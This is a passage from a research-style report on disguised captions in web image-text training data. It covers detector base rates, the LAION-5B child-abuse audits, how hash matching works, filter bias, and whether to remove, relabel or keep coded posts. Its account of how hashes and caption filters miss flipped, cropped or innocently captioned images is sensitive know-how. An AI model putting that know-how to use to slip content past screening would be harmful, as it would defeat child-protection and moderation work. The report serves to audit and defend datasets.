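With an either-or rule, a disguised caption cannot hide anything that the image detector would have found alone. A confident false description might, however, mislead a single model that processes the caption and picture together. For false descriptions, the most promising option is therefore an image detector trained without the sellers' words. Researchers could train one on carvings that scientists had tested to identify the material, then look for pairs where the detector identifies ivory but the caption says bone. Such detectors exist for children because people have labelled many photographs by age. A community's own images would first need the same kind of labelling.

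### How many flags would be right

In both of Creţu's test sets, more than one picture in ten showed a child. Disguised posts are probably much rarer in a web crawl, so, as with the coded restaurant reviews, even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag innocent pairs. The share of flags that are right is

*πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of pairs that are disguised, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate. Suppose that one pair in 1,000 is disguised and that a detector has the caption-only rates from CC3M. In 100,000 pairs it would find 59 of the 100 disguised ones and flag 5,894 others, so about 1% of its flags would be right. The table applies the same calculation to other methods from the benchmark.

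| Rates taken from | Disguised pairs found, out of 100 | All flags per 100,000 pairs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words "child" and "children" | 11 | 310 | 3.4% |
| Best caption-only method | 59 | 5,953 | 1.0% |
| Best image-only method | 88 | 10,977 | 0.8% |
| Best combination | 94 | 35,059 | 0.3% |

These rates are for finding children, so the table only shows how a detector of that quality would perform on something rare. It would probably find a smaller share of content whose captions were really disguised. The assumed frequency of one in 1,000 may also be too high. At one in 100,000, only about one caption-only flag in 10,000 would be correct.

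In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, the caption-only method would flag about 350 million pairs, of which about 3.4 million would have disguised captions. A person checking one flagged pair every ten seconds would need 110 years without a break to check them all. For half of the flagged pairs to have disguised captions, the method would need a false positive rate of about 0.06%, a hundredth of its actual rate.

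Requiring the caption and image detectors to agree before flagging a pair would help somewhat. If their errors were unrelated, 7% of the flags would be right and the method would find 52 of the 100 disguised pairs. But a community could then easily avoid a flag on any picture by giving it a bland caption.

### Site, account and comments

Evidence from outside the pair, such as its website, can narrow the search to places where disguises are more common. Hong and colleagues sorted pairs by website before reading the text, and so found the explicit captions that CommonPool's text filter had missed. About 5% of the captions from the selected sites were explicit. If disguised posts made up 5% of the pairs from some group of sites, about a third of the caption-only detector's flags there would be correct, compared with 1% in the crawl as a whole.

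Site categories work less well for communities that hide on mainstream platforms, because a category such as "shopping" or "social media" covers both the disguised posts and everything else on the platform. The web address stored with an image may not identify the page where it appeared, since many sites keep their images on separate servers. These servers were one of the most common categories in Hong's sample.

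An account is more informative because it connects posts that look harmless separately. Suppose that each account has 20 posts and that one account in 1,000 disguises all of them. At the caption-only rates, an average of about 12 posts would be flagged from a disguising account and one or two from an ordinary account. Selecting accounts with at least six flagged posts would catch nearly all the disguising accounts and about 0.08% of the rest, so a little over half of the selected accounts would be disguising their posts.

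That calculation wrongly assumes that false flags on an ordinary account are independent of one another. An honest dealer in bone carvings would use the suspicious words in every listing and might get 20 flags. Counting flags by account can add up a detector's mistakes as well as its correct flags, so a person would still have to check the goods or the conversations around them.

Comments are the only one of these signals in which people can state a hidden purpose outright, as viewers of the TikTok life hacks tried to do. Nobody has reported how often comments reveal that a post is disguised, or how many innocent posts attract similar comments. A community can also delete comments that reveal its purpose, or move the conversation to a private group.

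Platforms hold the comments and account histories for their own users' posts. A crawler usually doesn't save this information with the image-text pair, and the page may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone audits the dataset. A dataset builder who wanted to use the comments and histories would have to store at least the page's address, and preferably a copy of its text, when collecting the image. This would also mean keeping more personal information about millions of people who aren't disguising anything.

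## What audits of training sets found, and how they found it

Auditors of training sets have mostly looked for illegal images or hateful text, not disguised captions. Their work is direct evidence of what web datasets contain and which signals help people find it, but it applies to disguised posts only by analogy. In the best-known case, words in captions prompted the search, but most of the later work relied on the images.

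### How auditors searched LAION-5B

Before releasing LAION-5B in 2022, its builders tried to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described their method in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). They used a model to identify what each image showed, then compared the result with a list of unwanted keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords made sense, but at least one was a legal term that people who post such images avoid and that an image model is unlikely to have learned.

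In 2023 another researcher noticed that keywords in some image descriptions suggested abuse material, according to Jones (2023), in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*. The researcher couldn't get anyone to act and told Thiel, whose team submitted the suspicious sample to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse images. It found no matches. The captions may have been misleading, or the images may have been unknown to the service or already offline.

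The tip still led Thiel to design a wider search, which he published as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). It combined several methods:

1. The team selected the images most likely to be abuse material, judging by keywords and by the NSFW scores that came with the dataset. They sent the web addresses to PhotoDNA, so they never had to download or view the images.
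2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked the matches and weeded out mistakes.
3. For the confirmed images, the team looked up the numerical representations that a model had already computed and searched for the images with the closest ones. This nearest-neighbour search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, scored images that PhotoDNA had not matched. The Canadian centre checked those with the highest scores.
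5. The team compared fingerprints of the image files, which the dataset also included, with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of abuse material.

The search found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images. Some led to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, so avoiding obscure websites would not have kept those links out.

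Captions could help only to choose the first candidates. The later steps used the images or their files, so a bland caption did not make an image harder to detect at those steps. Thiel said that LAION's classifier had given most of the abuse images an NSFW probability above 90%. This is partly because he began with high-scoring images, so his search would have been more likely to miss abuse images with low scores.

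### Why hash matching finds only known images

PhotoDNA works by hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from an image or its file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for images their staff have verified, and a developer can check a dataset against such a list without seeing or storing anything illegal.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, depends on every bit of the file, so changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Perceptual hashes are based on what the picture looks like. *MONET* (2026), which documents an open dataset for image generators, describes a common version. It converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine. It then keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records a 1 for each one stronger than the median and a 0 for each one weaker. The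 distance between two images is the number of these 64 digits that differ.

This kind of hash usually survives resizing, mild compression and small overlays, but not flips, crops or colour shifts. A developer can catch more altered copies by accepting a larger distance, but then unrelated images with a similar layout start to match too. If hashes were random, comparing *M* images with *K* known hashes and accepting a distance of up to *d* would produce, on average,

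*M* × *K* × Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ C(64, *i*) / 2⁶⁴

false matches, where C(64, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 64 digits. For five billion images and 14 million known hashes, that is practically none at a distance of zero, about 2,600 at up to four and 316,000 at up to six. Photographs resemble one another far more than random codes do, so the real numbers would be higher.

No setting makes hash matching reliable for finding new images. *WasteBench* (2026), a test of litter-detection software, notes in its check for duplicate images that different photographs of similar objects get different hashes. Whatever the caption, a list of known ivory photographs could find the carved head again if another seller reused the picture, but not the next carving from the same workshop.

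### The withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. LAION (2024) describes how it then searched the whole dataset for known abuse images. It had computed cryptographic hashes of the images earlier that year to guard against tampering, and it could compare these hashes with other organisations' lists without opening any links. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, also supplied a few hashes of web addresses.

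| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without repeats | | 2,236 |

LAION removed the 2,236 links and released the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Anyone could compare the old and new versions to see which links were missing, and Thiel had worried that such a comparison would serve as a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time to hide the dangerous ones.

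LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to suspected material known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But a cryptographic hash misses a known image that someone has resized or recompressed, so even known material could exceed this bound. The count also excludes images that the partners had never seen. Thiel guessed that the true amount was two to five times what he had found, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000 images, which is compatible with LAION's result. About 30% of the links his team checked were already dead, so a developer who had downloaded the dataset earlier could have trained a model on images that auditors can no longer retrieve.

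LAION concluded that current filters alone aren't reliable enough and that dataset builders should also use hash lists. Thiel said that using them from the start would have removed all known samples, though that is optimistic for cropped or flipped copies.

In the wider clean-up, LAION removed an image with an NSFW score above 0.95 from the "research" version only if its text also contained suspicious keywords. An explicit image with a bland caption would stay in the dataset unless its hash was on a list. For the "research-safe" version, LAION removed images with scores above 0.45 whatever the text contained. This version lost about 176 million images in all, compared with 65 million for the "research" version. LAION says it chose 0.95 because no abuse match had scored lower, but its own log records 92 samples from Thiel that did.

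### Later finds in other training data

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified victims. Staff found the images by matching them against known images and by looking through the collection, not by reading captions.

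That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. Much of the difference probably comes from NudeNet's sources, which include adult sites, and from the manual review, which could find images that weren't on any list. The centre did not set out to find abuse material it didn't already know about, so its figure is also a minimum.

Amazon retracted almost all of the largest reported find after human reviewers checked it. In January, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, revealed that Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images from its AI training data. Amazon had used hash matching with a deliberately loose threshold and warned that this produced many false positives. The total for 2025 was 1,098,047 items from the public web. After the human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and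 retracted the other 99.60%. It repeated these figures in a letter to the US Senate (Amazon, 2026).

The original reports thus overstated the find about 250-fold. They were also of little use to investigators. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports left out the file, its hash, and where Amazon had found it. The loose threshold did little harm to the training data itself. Amazon removed about a million harmless items from a collection of billions, and it could catch altered copies that a stricter threshold would have missed.

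Other companies have found abuse material too. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 further reports in 2025 of material that companies said they had found in training data, although an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon made only "a handful" of reports. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found possible abuse material when scanning their training data and had reported it. Anthropic said it also scans its data but has had nothing to report.

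Auditors need a classifier to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI released one in November 2026 and published detailed performance figures. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes this publication as a first for the field. The classifier caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. An audit that relied on it could find uncatalogued images, even under innocent captions, but would undercount abuse of Black children if the test images were representative.

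### Harmless text removed and harmful text kept

Text filters remove some harmless text and miss some harmful text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean training text and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and answers. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two were classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The test sentences were in English, mentioned people's gender or origin, and came from a pool of 102,727 Common Crawl documents.

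The table shows how often the sexual word list and the three guardrails flagged sentences that mentioned each group.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

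Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates for ordinary sentences would be much lower. The selection makes the gaps hard to interpret. The sexual word list may account for a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people only because the other filters flagged fewer of them. The list of slurs, for example, flagged 3.5% of these sentences, against 5.7% of those about cisgender people. The guardrails were not used to select the sentences, so their results are better evidence of uneven treatment, but more of the sentences about women may really have been sexual.

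The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%. The toxicity classifiers flagged only 8.1% and 0.4%. This pattern suggests that many of the sentences came from pornographic pages, where nationalities serve as search terms, and were not flagged just for mentioning Central Americans. A developer who removed them would still have less text about the region.

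Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. In one case, a toxicity classifier flagged a description of how a wart is examined, which the students wanted to keep as health information. The team deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so these percentages are not ordinary error rates. The students agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46).

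The team also looked for harmful sentences that the filters had missed, using 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. MD-Judge classed 2,948 of them as toxic or demeaning, a category that three of the four filters should cover. This count probably overstates what the filters missed. If the students would have kept 91.3% of these 2,948 sentences too, only about 260 would count as harmful by their standard.

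Some sentences in the sample show how harmful text can avoid suspicious words. In one, a young woman offers "a very exclusive service" to a courteous, respectful man. All four filters passed it, but an annotator wanted to remove it for promoting prostitution and sexualising women on racial grounds. Most adults understand the euphemism, so it isn't a disguise, but it contains no more suspicious words than "small carved head, 43 grams". A filter that uses a list of sexual words can therefore keep this advertisement and remove a page of sex education.

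Stranisci and colleagues tested only text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Alam, Kanjula and colleagues (2025) examined both the images and the text used to pretrain LLaVA, a vision-language model. They removed 7,531 image-text pairs for toxic content, including hate speech, explicit imagery and targeted harassment. Checking both makes sense because Birhane's comparison of caption and image scores showed that hostile wording is a poor guide to which images are unsafe. To estimate how many of the removed pairs were harmless and how many toxic pairs remained, people would have to label samples of both the removed and the kept pairs.

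### Estimating what an audit missed

Audits that search for suspicious words or known images find only posts containing those words or copies of those images, so they cannot estimate how many disguised posts contain neither. For instance, queries on LAION-400M's search page showed that innocent words could bring up pornography, but not how much pornography the dataset contained.

Comparing two searches of the same dataset can give a rough estimate of what both missed. LAION's three lists produced 2,861 matches but only 2,236 different links, so about 625 links must have been on both the Canadian list and Thiel's. The Canadian list therefore included about 36% of Thiel's 1,714 matches. If its 1,129 matches were the same share of all such links in the dataset, the total would be 1,129 × 1,714 / 625, or about 3,100 links, nearly 900 more than LAION removed. This estimate is probably too low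 because Thiel had worked with the Canadian centre, so the two lists would overlap more than independent ones. The calculation also covers only material that one of the two searches had some chance of finding, so it can't detect a community whose images are on no list.

A random sample can, because every pair has a known chance of selection whatever its caption contains. Creţu and colleagues used their hand-labelled samples in a similar way, to measure how many pictures of children the detectors missed. Even the best method missed about 6%, enough to leave millions of such pictures in a dataset of billions. To do the same for disguised posts, an auditor could proceed as follows:

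1. Run the available caption and image detectors on the whole dataset, and divide it into the pairs they flag and the pairs they don't.
2. Draw random pairs from both groups, and retrieve the page, the account's other posts and any comments for each pair.
3. Have reviewers label the image without its caption, then judge whether the caption is accurate, and only then read the rest of the page. This separates false descriptions from concealed purposes. Some reviewers should know the communities well, as Shaveet's team recommended for eating-disorder videos.
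4. Mix in posts that insiders have already identified as disguised, to measure what share of them the reviewers recognise.
5. Scale the results up to the whole dataset.

The estimated number of disguised pairs is then

*D* = (1/*r*) × Σₕ *N*ₕ*x*ₕ/*n*ₕ

where *N*ₕ is the number of pairs in group *h*, *n*ₕ is the number that reviewers checked, *x*ₕ is the number they judged to be disguised, and *r* is the share of the planted posts that they recognised.

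Suppose detectors flag one million of 100 million pairs. Reviewers check 2,000 flagged pairs and find 100 disguised ones, which scales up to 50,000. They also check 10,000 unflagged pairs and find two, which scales up to 19,800. If the reviewers recognise every disguise (*r* = 1), the detectors caught about 72% of the disguised pairs.

That figure is uncertain because it rests on only two finds. The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged group runs from about 2,400 to 71,500 disguised pairs, so the detectors may have caught anything from 41% to 95%. Even if the reviewers had found none, up to about 30,000 could remain. If one in 100,000 unflagged pairs were disguised, an auditor would have to check 300,000 to expect three finds. That would take over 800 hours at ten seconds each, and far longer if the auditor also read the pages and comments.

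An auditor could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from websites or accounts where disguises seem more likely, as long as every other part of the dataset keeps some known chance of selection. The results would still depend on how well the reviewers recognise disguises. If they recognised 80% of the planted posts, dividing their estimate by 0.8 would correct for the disguised posts they missed only if the planted posts were as hard to recognise as those in the dataset. The planted posts may be easier, because insiders can supply only disguises that somebody has been willing to reveal.

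A university team could carry out such an audit itself for ivory listings or eating-disorder posts. Researchers cannot lawfully search for child abuse images, so an authorised organisation such as the Canadian centre would have to review those.

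## Whether to remove, relabel or keep disguised data

Once an audit has found disguised posts, the developer can remove them, give them new captions, or keep them with a label that marks them as disguised. The law requires developers to remove child abuse images, whatever the caption. Photographs of illegal ivory are usually legal to hold, as is most of what eating-disorder or anti-vaccine groups post, so the dispute is about material of this kind. No known study has compared the three options on disguised posts. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on other unwanted material and on ordinary captions that a model rewrote.

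### Removing the posts

The argument for removal has three premises:

1. A model learns to connect a word with a kind of content from training examples in which the two occur together.
2. The developer can find nearly all the examples that make the unwanted connection.
3. The model loses little else of value when they go.

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a technical list, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when the answer options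 were not shown together. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text did not undo the effect. Models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it lost that suppression after less than a tenth as much further training.

Filtering was much less effective against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests.

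Disguised posts could teach a model either a precise fact or a broad tendency. An example of a precise fact is that "carrot" meant vaccine in certain Facebook groups. Removing the posts should keep a model from learning this if the developer also removes the news reports that explain it. But a tendency to sexualise women in response to plain words would probably remain even if the developer removed every disguised post, because a model can also learn it from openly labelled pornography and much else.

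The second premise is the weakest. The list of terms worked in *Deep Ignorance* because a text about virology can hardly avoid its vocabulary, whereas people who disguise a post choose words that aren't on anyone's list. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much a filter's mistakes matter. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level of medical ability when they removed individual medical words and word pieces, but only about 30 times as much when they removed whole documents.

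They then reversed some of the filter's decisions at random. Even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A poor filter could still work if they set it to remove anything even slightly medical and trained a large enough model, but the model lost some of its other abilities. A filter set that way for disguised posts would also remove posts that really are about bone carvings or dance parties.

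Removing only the posts that are easy to find could even strengthen the connection that the developer wants to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset has 1,000 explicit pictures, 800 with openly sexual captions and 200 with an innocent phrase that has many honest uses elsewhere. A filter removes 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. That leaves 80 openly captioned pictures and 160 disguised ones, so the innocent phrase now accompanies two thirds of the explicit pictures instead of a fifth. For a CLIP model, what matters is the ratio to chance, which rises by a factor of

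(160/200) / (240/1,000) ≈ 3.3

A text-to-image model would do slightly better than before, because 40 fewer explicit pictures now accompany the phrase.

Removal can also change what models draw for innocent words, which counts against the third premise. When Creţu and colleagues filtered pictures of children out of the training data for image generators, the models had more trouble drawing a playground for the prompt "playground", and a young woman for "woman" or "mother". The filtering still didn't stop the models from drawing a child wearing glasses, the harmless test case, because some pictures of children had slipped through and the models could combine them with what they had learned about glasses.

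The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering NSFW content and unnecessary personal data out of a language model's training data, as well as plans for more specific detection of individual harms. Filtering is a reasonable way to deal with undisguised pornography, but it catches a disguised post only if the filter can recognise the content without relying on the post's wording.

### Writing new captions

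A model learns from the pairing of words and picture, so relabelling changes the words and keeps the picture. This works if a captioning model can describe what the picture shows, and if nothing false from the original caption gets into the new one.

In *From Pixels to Prose*, Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) had a Google model write captions for 16 million web images. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) did the same for 1.3 billion with an open model. The examples below show what this relabeling does. The first three come from these two datasets, with the new captions shortened, and the last is invented.

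| Original text | New caption |
|---|---|
| "Perfect 15 Incredible Small Bathroom Decorating Ideas" | Three stacks of folded hand towels, pink, blue and white |
| "Western Kingbird" | A small grey and yellow bird with a black beak on a branch |
| "Buckle", with the name of a motorcycle group | A silver motorcycle charm with the group's name and "Blood & Honor" |
| "Carved bovine bone head" | A small carved head in a pale, polished material |

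The new caption for the towels is clearly better than the original. The kingbird's new caption no longer names the bird, and the carved head's drops a false name but doesn't supply the right one. The buckle's new caption includes a slogan that the original left out, but doesn't explain what the slogan can mean. "Blood and honour" was a motto of the Hitler Youth and is the name of a neo-Nazi music network. The maker may have meant something else by it, and the seller may have had no reason for omitting it. A captioning model can thus copy a coded phrase into the training text without its meaning.

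GPT-4V gave 10,000 of the new captions an average rating of 4.14 out of 5 for fluency and accuracy, compared with 3.71 for the originals. But when Li, Tu and colleagues trained CLIP models on different mixtures of old and new captions, those trained only on new captions performed worst.

| Share of original captions | ImageNet accuracy | Correct caption ranked first | Correct image ranked first |
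|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 40.5% |
| None | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

ImageNet's categories include many breeds and species, so the loss of names like "Western Kingbird" probably explains part of the drop. Another explanation for such results, given in *TIPSv2* (2026), is that very detailed captions make it too easy to match each picture with its text, so the model learns less. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Facebook and Instagram videos. Compared with users' own captions, captions written by a model improved search but lowered classification accuracy. The developers attribute the lower accuracy to repetitive phrasing.

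The proportion of original captions matters a great deal for disguised text. Li and Tu's team used 80% original captions for their main models, so a model trained that way would still be trained on "carved bovine bone head" four times out of five. A developer who wants both good names and no disguises would have to replace the suspicious captions specifically, which again requires finding them.

Image generators depend less on the original text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes rewriting captions with vision-language models as standard practice in the industry. For *i1* (2026), Zeng, Luo and colleagues generated one long caption for each of 168 million images, using only the image and a request to describe it in detail. The resulting three-billion-parameter generator performs about as well as leading models. With this method, the seller's phrase never reaches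 the generator through the image's caption. The phrase might still reach it through the text encoder, which turns prompts into numbers, because the encoder is a language model with its own training data.

Other developers deliberately show the captioning model the original alt text. Singla's team sometimes did this because alt text can supply a name like "Taj Mahal" where the model would otherwise write "white marble mausoleum". *TIPSv2* and *OpenVision 2* (2025) use the same method. In *OpenVision 2*, training on model-written captions raised the score on questions about text in pictures by 5.1 points over training on raw alt text. But showing the model alt text could also restore a false term like "bovine bone", because the model can't easily check the material of a carving from a photograph and is likely to repeat the word it is given. It is unknown how often false terms survive this step.

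### Whether captioning models leave things out

Rewriting captions could also create a new mismatch if captioning models describe sensitive pictures in softened terms. This might be worse than the original problem, because models learn consistent errors most easily. Communities use many different phrases as cover, but one captioning model might apply the same mild phrase to millions of similar pictures.

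The evidence for this is suggestive at most. A toxicity detector flagged 0.75% of the original captions in Singla's collection and 0.13% of the new ones. Some of that drop must be an improvement, since web captions can add hostile or sexual words to harmless pictures, but some may come from new captions that leave out what the pictures show. Nobody compared the flagged captions with their images, so we can't tell how much of the drop each explains. Google's service also refused to process some images, which removes them rather than softening their captions.

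*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives clearer examples of softened captions, which GPT-4o wrote when told to be positive where possible. Asked only for a brief caption, it described a littered area with discarded bottles and used syringes. With the positive instruction, it wrote a slogan about keeping communities clean and green, and it captioned a forest fire with a tribute to nature's resilience. These few examples show that a developer's prompt can cause the problem, but they don't show that captioning models soften content by default.

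At least one method that aims to stop image generators from producing explicit pictures, *VCE* (2025), deliberately creates captions with this kind of omission. It instructs a captioning model to describe an explicit image without mentioning nudity, so that the caption can be used to generate a harmless counterpart. If someone later paired that caption with the original image in a training set, it would have the same effect as a disguised caption.

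People can also mislead a captioning model by altering the picture. Wu and colleagues did so with changes too small for a person to notice. Nobody has reported communities altering their pictures this way.

Relabeling doesn't help much when the original caption was true. "Girl with a fawn" would become "a girl sits in the grass beside a fawn", and the eating-disorder post would look as innocent as before. A more detailed caption that described the girl as very thin might help, because a model trained on it could connect her body with the word "thin" instead of "fawn". But the picture doesn't show the purpose of the post, so a captioning model given only the picture can't add it.

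### Keeping the posts with labels

The argument for keeping disguised posts starts from what people will ask models to do:

1. Platforms and dataset builders need models that recognise coded posts.
2. A model recognises a code better if its training included examples.
3. A label helps the model keep the coded use of a word apart from the ordinary one.
4. Developers can stop a model from imitating what it has learned to recognise.

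Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the second and fourth premises on toxic language. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25% of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. They also produced more toxic text as the 4chan share rose to 20%, but the researchers could correct this more easily. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of one set of test prompts.

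| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes. The researchers think a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. Strong steering, however, made the model trained with 4chan data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit was greatest with ten per cent 4chan data and began to shrink above that.

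4chan posts are mostly open about their hostility, so they are a poor match for posts that hide it. Rathi and Radford's work suggests that this difference matters. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions, apparently because medical words were unfamiliar. They point out that toxicity is harder, since a model will have seen the same words in harmless contexts. The same is true of code words. A model trained without the vaccine groups' posts would still have seen "dance party" elsewhere, so the phrase would give it no reason to refuse. This favours keeping examples, but each one needs enough context for the model to tell the coded use from the ordinary one.

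The experiment didn't label the 4chan posts, so it supports keeping them more than labelling them. Li and Chen's team did compare their results with two earlier methods that attach a toxicity rating to each training text. The better method lowered the score on the same prompts to 19.0, but on a second set the score was still 30.1, compared with 31.2 for clean data without ratings.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from labels. They rated web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of it. They then trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and finally on school mathematics, which tends to weaken those refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still succeeded.

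| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus markers in unsafe text | About 8% |

The researchers inserted a special symbol, the marker, at 5% of positions in unsafe passages. When the trained model writes, a program can check how likely the marker is to come next in each candidate continuation and discard the half where it is most likely. Adding markers only during the later, shorter stage of training left the figure at about 30%. Each step builds on the previous ones, so the results don't show what markers would achieve alone. The rewritten text also added about 100 billion tokens of new material. Still, removal alone did slightly worse than doing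 nothing.

A rewritten caption could explain a concealed purpose, which a new description of the picture cannot do. One of Maini and colleagues' examples turns a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. Similarly, "Small carved head, 43 grams" might become a note that ivory sellers often give exact weights. But the writer has to know the seller's purpose first, and a wrong guess would falsely imply that an honest seller deals in ivory.

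In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples led the network to associate an error with a patch rather than with the digit's shape. A label that the developer deliberately adds to disguised data would play the same role as the patch. If the training data also included many honest uses of "bovine bone", a model might associate the ivory meaning with the label and keep the ordinary meaning for the unlabeled phrase. Nobody has tried this with real codes.

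One objection to labeling is that it needs the same detector as removal. If 99 flags in 100 are wrong, the labels would mostly mark innocent posts and teach the model very little. A wrong label does less damage than a wrong deletion, since the post stays in the dataset, but it may teach the model to treat honest sellers or support groups as suspicious.

The other objection is to the second premise, because a model may not need to be trained on a code to recognize it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered questions about the removed biology well. A moderation model could similarly receive a current list of codes with each post. Moderators can update the list in an afternoon, whereas training data is out of date before the model is released. But the list contains only codes that someone has exposed. The case for keeping disguised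 data therefore depends on whether training on many old disguises helps a model notice a new one, and no known experiment answers that question.

### Choosing by use

| Use of the model | False descriptions | Concealed purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public image generator | Rewrite captions from the image alone | Remove content the generator shouldn't draw, whatever its caption |
| Image search or classification | Replace known false captions and keep the rest | Little to gain from a new caption |
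| General chatbot | Keep articles that explain codes, and label or remove the posts | The same |
| Moderation or dataset screening | Keep the posts, labelled, with their original wording | Keep the page and comments too |

An image generator doesn't have to learn the ivory sellers' phrase, so little is lost by rewriting its training captions. Developers should first use an image detector to find pictures to remove, because a model can learn to draw explicit pictures from well-captioned ones. Search and classification models need names that only people supply, and rewriting every caption would remove thousands of good names along with a few false ones.

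A general chatbot should be able to tell a worried parent what a hashtag means. It can learn this from news reports and research without training on the posts themselves, but not if the developer removes those sources too. The case for removing the posts is stronger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because other people can then switch off steering or leave out the check for markers.

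The strongest reason to keep the original material is to train a moderation model. Its developer needs the captions as the community wrote them, and rewriting destroys these unless the dataset stores both versions, as Singla's does. Where a post's purpose is concealed, the developer also needs the replies and the account's other posts. Such a collection is sensitive because it would list the codes and the people who use them, including the recovery group that calls itself a gardening club. A labelled training set would need the care that Alfino and Roberts took with the ivory codes, with access limited to people who moderate or study the posts.
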